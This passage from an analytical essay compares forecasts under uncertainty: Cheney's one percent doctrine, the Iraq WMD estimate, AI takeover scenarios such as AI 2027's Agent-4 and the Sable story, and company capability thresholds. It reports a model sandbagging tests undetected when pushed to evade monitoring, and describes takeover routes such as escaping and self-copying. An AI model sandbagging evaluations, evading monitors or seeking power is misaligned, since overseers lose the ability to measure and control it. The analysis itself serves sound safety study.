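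Another reply is that a careful person compares alternatives. In a class recorded by MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker defending the principle pointed out that a government that bans a chemical must then deal with whatever replaces it. He argued that people who apply the principle properly, when uncertainties are great, have to consider the alternatives. For missiles, these included deterrence, a negotiated freeze on tests, and Garwin's proposal for ship-based interceptors near North Korea. Supporters of a limited national defence could add that a few dozen interceptors would hardly threaten Russia's thousands of warheads, so *H* would be small.

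These replies answer the charge that the principle is empty, but they also make it much less distinctive. A government that takes only cost-effective precautions, and compares each with its alternatives, needs at least rough estimates of *p*, *r*, *C* and *H*.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 Tenet and his colleagues briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on a meeting that Osama bin Laden had held with Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan a few weeks before the 11 September attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind described Cheney's reaction in his book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour segment of the same name. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb, the government had to respond as if it were "a certainty". He added that it was not about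 "our analysis".

A nuclear explosion in a city would be so destructive that even a 1 per cent chance of one easily justifies many precautions, including questioning the scientists, tracking nuclear material and putting heavy pressure on Pakistan. If Cheney meant only that officials should not wait for a preponderance of evidence, he was right.

But treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty exaggerates how much a precaution is worth. If an attack would cause a loss of $1 trillion, a precaution that would prevent all of it is worth up to $10 billion when the chance of attack is 1 per cent, and up to $1 trillion when the attack is certain. A larger loss would raise both figures, but the second would still be a hundred times the first. The doctrine therefore applies maximin to any threat with at least a 1 per cent chance, and it fails in the same way maximin does. If there were also a 1 per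 cent chance that attacking Pakistan would put its nuclear weapons in terrorists' hands, Cheney would have had to treat that as a certainty too.

It is unclear how far the remark became policy. Cheney was talking about one case, and the general doctrine is Suskind's interpretation. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind said it guided American policy for years and made "mere suspicion" the standard for action. In Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, he applied it to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) agreed with Suskind that there was more to the doctrine than its literal wording, since the Bush administration had obviously not treated every one-per-cent threat as certain. There are too many such threats for any government to do so.

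### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

Thielmann saw the Rumsfeld report as a forerunner of the intelligence failure over Iraq, but most of the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 does not follow the same pattern. If it did, one would expect the agencies to have written that Iraq could have forbidden weapons, and politicians to have taken this to mean that it had them. The Estimate's main conclusions, which appear in the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, show the difference.

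| Judgement in October 2002 | Kind of claim | Agencies' confidence | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | Fact | High | Searchers found no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one |
| Iraq is likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Likelihood | Moderate | Searchers concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its programme since 1991 |
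| Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year of getting enough weapons-grade material | Conditional | High | Never tested |
| In desperation, Saddam might help al-Qaeda attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons | Possibility | Low | Searchers found no stockpile for him to share |

The agencies stated the most damaging claim, that Iraq already had such weapons, as fact, so politicians who repeated it were not misreading a "could". The agencies were more tentative about what Saddam might do with the weapons than about whether he had them. The classified version at least marked its opening claim as a judgement, "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began "Iraq has continued".

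President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out what had gone wrong. Its 2005 report said the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, and blamed poor information, bad analysis and a failure to tell readers how much rested on assumptions.

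According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, earlier estimates had said that Iraq *could* have biological weapons. The agencies changed this to "has", largely on the word of one man, code-named Curveball, who had invented his claim that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. In this case, the analysts were wrong to drop "could".

In another case, the analysts did infer what Iraq was doing from what it could do. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. Many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency treated this as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

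The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought the tubes were more likely meant for artillery rockets. In 1996, Iraq had declared to inspectors that it had rockets with tubes of the same size and alloy. The tubes were so poorly suited to enrichment that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

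Iraq's small drones are a similar case. They were technically able to carry a biological weapon, and the agencies judged that one drone under development was "probably intended" to do so. Air Force intelligence disagreed because its size suggested it was meant for reconnaissance. The WMD Commission thought the agencies should have called biological attack a possible use, but not necessarily the intended one.

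The parallel with 1998 is partly right. In both cases people reasoned from an enemy's abilities to its intentions, and gave little weight to a lack of evidence because the enemy was good at hiding things. Both cases also involved an unknown starting date. In 1997 the agencies thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough nuclear material for a bomb, but could not tell whether that period had begun.

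The Rumsfeld commissioners mostly kept the conditions attached to their estimates, whereas the Iraq analysts changed "could" to "is" before any politician read their work. Some of those analysts even treated contrary evidence as support. When Iraq claimed that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story", so Iraq could say or do almost nothing to disprove the theory.

The analysts should have given more thought to the possibility that Saddam had secretly destroyed his chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War to escape sanctions, while letting Iran and others believe he still had them. In twelve years, the agencies did not produce a single paper examining this. A senior intelligence officer told the commission it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as a "red-team" exercise. The commission accepted that such a paper would probably not have changed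 the agencies' conclusion, but it would have warned policymakers that the weapons might not exist. The commission recommended setting up groups to challenge the prevailing view, and wanted them to do more than take a harder line, which is what the outside experts of the 1976 "B team" had done.

United Nations inspections, which resumed in the autumn of 2002, also gave the government a less drastic way to narrow the range of probabilities before it chose war. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carried out the nuclear inspections, concluded that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets. When the agency received documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. The CIA could have examined copies months earlier but had not tried to authenticate them.

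## Do AI takeover scenarios say what could happen or what will?

Inspectors could check the agencies' claims about Iraq by visiting its factories, but nobody can inspect the AI systems that people fear might take over, because no company has built them yet. Writers on AI takeover argue instead from trends, analogies and stories, and readers of a vivid story may not know whether it is meant as a prediction or only to show what is possible.

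Three works from 2025 set out the main positions, and each makes a different kind of claim. *AI 2027* is a forecast with dates. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, forecasts slow change and rejects basing policy on probabilities of catastrophe.

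### The forecast in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. Training has given Agent-4 goals different from the ones its makers wrote down, and it plans to design a successor that serves it instead of them. Safety staff find signs of this, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one of the story's two endings the company slows down, and in the other it races on and the AI eventually kills everyone.

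Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. He and his colleagues call it their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, but they also call it one of many possible futures. Both descriptions are fair, because a story with so many steps can be more likely than any other and still be very unlikely. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that the real future would probably differ from the scenario in many ways.

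The group chose one detailed story partly because it thought nobody had written a good one. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that he knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events from start to finish. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the result "rigorously researched science fiction" and quoted Lifland: "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging."

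AI 2027 gives 2027 as the *most likely* year for AI to match top human experts at nearly everything, but many readers took the title to mean that this would probably happen by then. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance to the years before 2027, 18 per cent to 2027, 14 to 2028, 11 to 2029 and 9 to 2030, and spreads the rest over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, yet there is an 82 per cent chance that it is wrong, and the running total does not pass 50 per cent until 2030. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he saw an even chance, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

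Newspapers later reported that the forecasters had lost confidence in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* names several articles, including one in the Guardian, that implied the group had been confident of that year or that compared its old most likely year with a new median. Comparing the two made the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast look about a year longer than it was. His median had moved to the end of 2030 by January 2026. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. It added a note to the scenario in November 2025, seven months after publication.

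### Grading the forecast

Unlike the Rumsfeld commissioners, Kokotajlo and his colleagues made many dated predictions that people can check. They have also done the first checking themselves.

| Date of review | Real progress compared with the scenario | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% as fast | AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029 |
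| August 2026 | About 70 to 90% as fast | At 75%, AI fully automates coding in mid-2027 |
| November 2026 | AI is speeding up research five months ahead of schedule | AI probably surpasses human AI researchers in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported mixed results. The scenario had AI systems scoring 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of the predicted June.

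In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may account for part of the improvement. They acknowledged that the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, although it does so in the scenario's chapter for mid-2026.

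These grades measure how fast AI is improving. None of the predictions for 2025 or 2026 tests the part of the story that matters most for takeover, in which Agent-4 turns against its makers and they fail to stop it. Even if every benchmark prediction up to September 2027 proved correct, all the later predictions could still be wrong.

The AI Futures Project's median forecasts moved later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's date for the "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

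The biggest change came in November, after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

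The conclusion depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, the part due to AI would be only about 1.2 times, and actual progress would probably be behind the scenario again. The forecasters tried several other methods, most of which also pointed to 2027 or 2028, but they named the METR report as their biggest source.

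### From "will" to "if"

In August the group also decided that its forecasts would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its members had never settled whether they were forecasting when AI would reach each milestone in the real world or when it would do so if nobody slowed it down.

This turned a likelihood estimate into a conditional one, like the Rumsfeld Commission's estimate of five years from a decision. If governments or companies slow AI development and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, that would not make the forecast wrong. The group thought the conditional version was more informative, and it is useful to someone deciding whether to call for a slowdown. But anyone who wants to know what will happen also needs to estimate the chance of a slowdown.

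The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". He thought a plan was equally bad if it needed more time than that or if it would fail should 2027 pass without incident. He quoted Lifland's fear that humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". Lifland gave no odds for this, although he had just published odds for the arrival of superhuman AI. An OpenAI employee complained that some people used such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean something much milder.

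### A critic of the model

The physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the calculations behind the dates in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The post examined the group's forecast of when there would be a "superhuman coder", a system that does an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. The forecasting model used METR's measure of *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

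The forecasters gave about a 40 per cent chance to a curve on which the time horizon doubles repeatedly and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6. These times add up to a finite total:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. Even an AI system that could at first do only a nanosecond's worth of human work would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

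The curve also hides how much the forecasters disagreed. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, 80 times the month and a half that his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought it would need. But if a year has 2,000 working hours, a curve starting at 15 minutes reaches the lower requirement after about 29 months and the higher one after about 37, so the dates are only eight months apart.

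Many other curves fit the same data. The six that titotal drew as examples put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. He endorsed none of them and advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid him $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several, but said the critique did not overturn their core conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent's colleagues had disagreed widely about what odds that phrase meant, but Lifland also gave figures. His revised models had median dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, and still gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of them by the end of 2027. He said that someone who ruled out the disputed curve but accepted the rest of the model would still get more than 10 per cent.

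By then the two sides were defending different claims. Much of titotal's critique was about whether the model was as rigorous as it appeared, and a reader could accept all of it and still think 2027 was possible. Even some readers who defended the forecast doubted the curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, says its author had already set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to different views of how closely a model should match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match.

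Later evidence partly supports each side. In the February grading, coding time horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as on a typical model path that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the group's public graph, which contained an error. One of titotal's complaints had been that the graph did not match the model. By August the group itself wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

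### Forecasts of a quieter 2027

The scenario's writers offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and some critics published their own predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year "nothing particularly scary" will have happened beyond the hype of 2025, and that AI will be "still not meaningfully self-improving". Its author imagined gloating at Christmas 2027, but admitted that this would not count unless he first registered the predictions publicly.

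This is fairer than waiting to see what happens and then claiming to have expected it. The wording is hard to score, though, because people will disagree about what is scary. METR's finding that AI had already sped up Anthropic's research counts against the prediction about self-improvement, but its author could argue that the speedup doesn't satisfy the word "meaningfully".

A forecaster can also dispute the date by giving odds. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6 per cent, after defining the term so that the prediction could be proved wrong. This answers one likelihood estimate directly with another, and readers will be able to score both against what happens.

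### A certain ending and an uncertain path

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone will die. They give no date. In the terms used for missiles, they put the chance of disaster close to 1 if someone decides to build. They don't predict whether anyone will make that decision, and they want governments to agree never to make it.

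Part of their book is a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control and eventually destroys humanity. They tell readers that events will not happen this way. They illustrate the difference between "easy calls" and "hard calls" with an ice cube in hot water. Nobody can predict where each molecule will go, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Similarly, an amateur playing the best chess program cannot foresee its moves but can be sure of losing.

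Showing that one of Sable's tricks would fail therefore doesn't undermine their main claim. To undermine it, a critic would have to argue that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, or that people could contain one much more intelligent than they are. The analogies are also weaker than they look. People are sure the chess program will win because it has beaten strong players thousands of times, and sure ice will melt because they have seen it happen. Humanity has never faced a superintelligence, so confidence in the ending has to come entirely from the argument.

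### The case against odds

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades. They distinguish three steps: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and persuading organisations to change how they work. Each takes time, and they expect the last to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. An AI system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anybody let it make important decisions, so they doubt scenarios in which a company hands control to an untested system.

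They also object to probabilities of catastrophe. In a 2024 essay, they argued that a probability deserves a policymaker's trust only if similar events have happened often enough to count or a well-tested theory predicts the outcome. Neither applies to extinction by AI. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can show that a forecaster is good at judging events that have never happened. They prefer policies that make society more resilient whether or not the risk is large.

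Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 10 per cent can look more solid than it is. But a government that chooses resilience over a ban on superintelligence is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were too low to justify the ban, even if it never gives a number. Their own argument also depends on judgements of likelihood, since "slow" and "decades" are forecasts. They could reasonably answer that the history of other technologies gives them better evidence for those forecasts than anyone has for predicting a takeover.

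### One route or many

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave an example of how an AI might kill everyone. It would email DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then persuade someone to mix the proteins. These would assemble themselves into tiny machines, which could build "diamondoid bacteria" that spread through the air. In 2023 titotal looked into the science and found that researchers were nowhere near making such things. In his critique of *AI 2027*, titotal wrote that he was still confident there would be "no diamondoid bacteria anytime soon".

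Yudkowsky had already answered this objection by calling the route a "lower bound", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would find a better method if this one failed. The critic can then ask for the better method, find that improbable too, and be told that there are others. Neither has made a mistake in logic, but the critic is asking how likely one particular route is to work, while Yudkowsky is talking about the chance that at least one route works.

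The difference can be large. Suppose that a route has six steps, each with a 70 per cent chance given the ones before:

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

A critic can fairly call this route unlikely. If there are five such routes and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.12)⁵ ≈ 0.47

But routes to takeover are not independent. All of them require that someone builds a very capable AI, that it wants power, and that its makers deploy it. If the five routes share their first three steps and differ only in the last three, the chance is

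0.7³ × (1 − (1 − 0.7³)⁵) ≈ 0.30

Even with a thousand routes, the probability could never exceed 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, because every route fails if any of the shared steps does. Each added route raises the probability by less than the one before, and refuting routes one at a time lowers it only a little, so advocates and critics would both do better to argue about the shared steps.

People in this debate do not usually mention the Rumsfeld Commission, but its report had the same structure. In it, ships, purchased missiles and foreign bases were separate routes that all began with a hostile government's decision.

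### Does multiplying stages mislead?

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely the shared steps were. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI with advanced abilities that can plan and understands its own situation | 65% |
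| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that avoid harmful power-seeking are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022.

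Soares thought the answer was far too low, and in published comments on the report he partly blamed the method. Yudkowsky had earlier named the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who divide an event into stages tend to give each stage a moderate probability that sounds cautious, and multiplying these probabilities gives a tiny result. They may also forget that the world would be different by the later stages. For example, if companies had already built and deployed AI that was hard to make safe, the chance of serious harm should be higher than it seems today.

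Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and calculated that a 50 per cent chance at each would give him about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove that estimate wrong, but the stages were clearly not independent. A candidate who survives the first three has shown that he is stronger than people thought, which should raise his chances in the rest.

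Soares later argued, in a 2022 essay, that multiplying probabilities could also make disaster look likely, because it is survival that needs many things to go right. Researchers must solve the technical problem, companies must use the solution, and the rest of the world must not spoil it. The first critic had multiplied six chances of 70 per cent to put the probability of disaster at 12 per cent. If survival instead requires six steps with the same chances, its probability is 12 per cent and disaster's is 88 per cent.

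Both ways of dividing the problem are valid, and with correct conditional probabilities they would give the same answer. But people may choose moderate figures in both cases, which makes whichever outcome they divide into stages look unlikely. Small changes also compound, so raising each of six stages from 70 to 90 per cent raises the overall probability from 12 to 53 per cent. Anyone using Carlsmith's method should therefore also divide the opposite outcome into stages, and be suspicious if the two totals add up to much less than 100 per cent.

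Carlsmith knew about the problem and stated his probabilities conditionally to reduce it. His dispute with Soares was mostly over particular premises, especially how hard it is to build AI that does not seek power. His table is useful because it shows where they disagreed.

### Putting both sides in a room

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion among 22 people would narrow such differences. The "concerned" group were experts on AI and its risks, and the "sceptics" were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events in the short term. The organisers asked them to debate and to look for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk from AI by 2100.

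At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The organisers expected that resolving one of the best cruxes would close about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of roughly 20.

The groups' estimates were much closer for a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many sceptics evidently thought AI was dangerous, but expected its dangers to arrive later or to stop short of extinction this century.

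People can also agree about what they will observe and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone can expect human-level AI later than others do without expecting slower benchmark progress, because he considers benchmarks weaker evidence of how close it is. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company. A new benchmark record will not settle such a disagreement.

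In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* writers published a joint list of points of agreement. They wrote that AI would behave as a normal technology until somebody developed "strong AGI", and that if strong AGI arrived soon, the world would not be normal at all. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, and that AI should not control critical systems. Their remaining disagreement was largely about how soon strong AGI would arrive and how quickly people would put it to use.

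### Four parts of a takeover claim

A claim that AI will take over combines four claims:

P(takeover) = P(capability) × P(propensity) × P(opportunity) × P(nobody stops it)

The system must be able to take control, be inclined to do so, have access to the computers, money or people it would need, and either escape detection or survive attempts to shut it down. Each probability is for one of these conditions, given that the earlier ones are met.

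| Part | *AI 2027* | Yudkowsky and Soares | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Probably within a few years | Certain if someone builds superintelligence; no date | Doubt that it will come quickly |
| Propensity | Likely on current methods, with great uncertainty about which goals | Nearly certain on current methods | A speculative risk |
| Opportunity | The company hands over its own security and much of its daily work | The AI will find or create one | Organisations will demand proof of reliability first |
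| Nobody stops it | Depends on a choice, so there are two endings | Nearly certain once it exists | Ordinary safeguards and human control can prevent it |

Kokotajlo and his colleagues carefully distinguish the first two parts. In the chapter for January 2027, a safety team finds that Agent-2 could escape and copy itself, and they add that this shows only what the model is capable of, "not whether it would 'want' to do this". They also write that there is no consensus about what goals early human-level AI would have, and that they describe Agent-4's goals in detail only because the project required something concrete. Readers can easily forget this uncertainty because the story has a definite villain.

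Most of titotal's critique and nearly all the new evidence from 2026 concern only the date in the first part. When Lifland and his colleagues moved their forecast to 2027, they urged an immediate pause and added that companies were "not on track" to give a superhuman AI researcher the right goals. The claim about goals is a claim about propensity, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed does not support it. Someone could accept all the November update's claims about dates and still think that the systems will follow instructions.

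Some invented figures show why better evidence about capability may not bring the two sides together. Suppose a sceptic gives the four parts 40, 30, 20 and 5 per cent, and a concerned expert gives them 80, 70, 70 and 50:

sceptic: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent

concerned: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.196, or about 20 per cent

These match the two medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. Suppose both people become certain, after seeing new systems, that AI is capable of taking over. The first part is then 100 per cent for each, so the sceptic's estimate rises to 0.3 per cent and the concerned expert's to 24.5 per cent. Although they now agree about what AI could do, the gap between their estimates has grown from about 19 percentage points to 24.

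## Why do AI safety rules turn on what a model could do?

A company with a new model has to decide whether to release it, and cannot wait for the sceptic and the concerned expert to agree about takeover. OpenAI and Anthropic make that decision under safety policies they wrote themselves. Both companies first assess the model's capability, which is the first of the four parts of a takeover claim, and later consider what the model is inclined to do.

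### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Models that reach High must have adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical must have them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. The table gives examples from both policies.

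| Threshold | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage, if something directed it to, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
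| Anthropic: automated research | Replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress |

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be "plausible", meaning that someone can identify a causal chain from the model to the harm. Nobody has to show that the chain is likely, so this is an estimate of what could happen rather than what will.

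Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, depends on whether the company's systems could plausibly commit sabotage "if directed toward this goal". Anthropic assumes the intent, as the Rumsfeld Commission did with hostile countries.

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, its propensity to cause harm matters because a low propensity is one reason to think the model is safe anyway. OpenAI accepts arguments that a capable model will not cause harm on its own because it reliably follows instructions, monitors would catch it, or it lacks the access it would need. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit sabotage. It expects this argument to depend at first on what the systems cannot do, and later also on monitoring and on evidence that they are not inclined to deceive.

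### Why capability comes first

Developers have good reason to assume that some people will try to misuse a model. Whether one government will decide to build a missile is uncertain, but a popular AI model has many users. If one user in a million would try to make a biological weapon, ten million users would include about ten such people, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 22,000. Whether any of them succeeds depends largely on how much the model can help and how well its safeguards work.

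This reasoning does not apply to a model that acts on its own, since its propensity could be low everywhere. But a model that cannot sabotage its developer is safe in that respect whatever its goals are, so evidence of low capability is enough without evidence about propensity. Evidence about propensity is harder to get, because a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The Gates panel complained that the 1995 missile analysts had studied means much more carefully than motive, and AI developers are even more tempted to do the same.

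Capability tests can underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best software tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It still regards each result as "a lower bound" on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. A poor result may only mean that the testers did not find the right method.

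A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable released model, reported that Astra could underperform in tests without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The finding doesn't show what Astra does unprompted, but it does mean that a developer who concludes a model can't do something is assuming that the model tried. Even the measurement of capability therefore depends partly on propensity.

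### Safeguards for what nobody can rule out

Until 2026 Anthropic had an explicit rule for uncertain cases. When Anthropic first applied the rule, it explained that a model needed stronger safeguards if the model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone who thought weaker safeguards were enough.

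The model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and the threshold was whether it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main evidence in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some test tasks related to such weapons, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Neither finding showed that a novice could build a weapon with its help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that "we can't rule it out".

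The new safeguards, called ASL-3, included programs that screen questions and answers for help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic expected the safeguards to raise computing costs moderately and block some legitimate requests. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the costs to the company as "reasonable".

OpenAI took similar precautions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software for its user, as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent would help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High capability in cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reported that the success rate of OpenAI's models in hacking exercises had risen from 27 per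 cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November. Such exercises are weaker evidence of how models would perform against real, defended systems. A High rating required extra protection against misuse and theft but did not require OpenAI to stop developing the model.

The Critical level has more serious consequences. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, from a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

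On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. By then it had much better evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found two unknown ones while taking it. In tests led by experts, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI had been right to take precautions 25 days before the declaration. Anthropic, by contrast, still described its evidence on biological weapons as ambiguous nine months after it released Opus 4.

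The precautions for Astra slowed OpenAI's research and took extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research, including a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It estimated that monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitored. Not all of this resulted from the Critical rating, because OpenAI had begun the pause in response to an incident in July.

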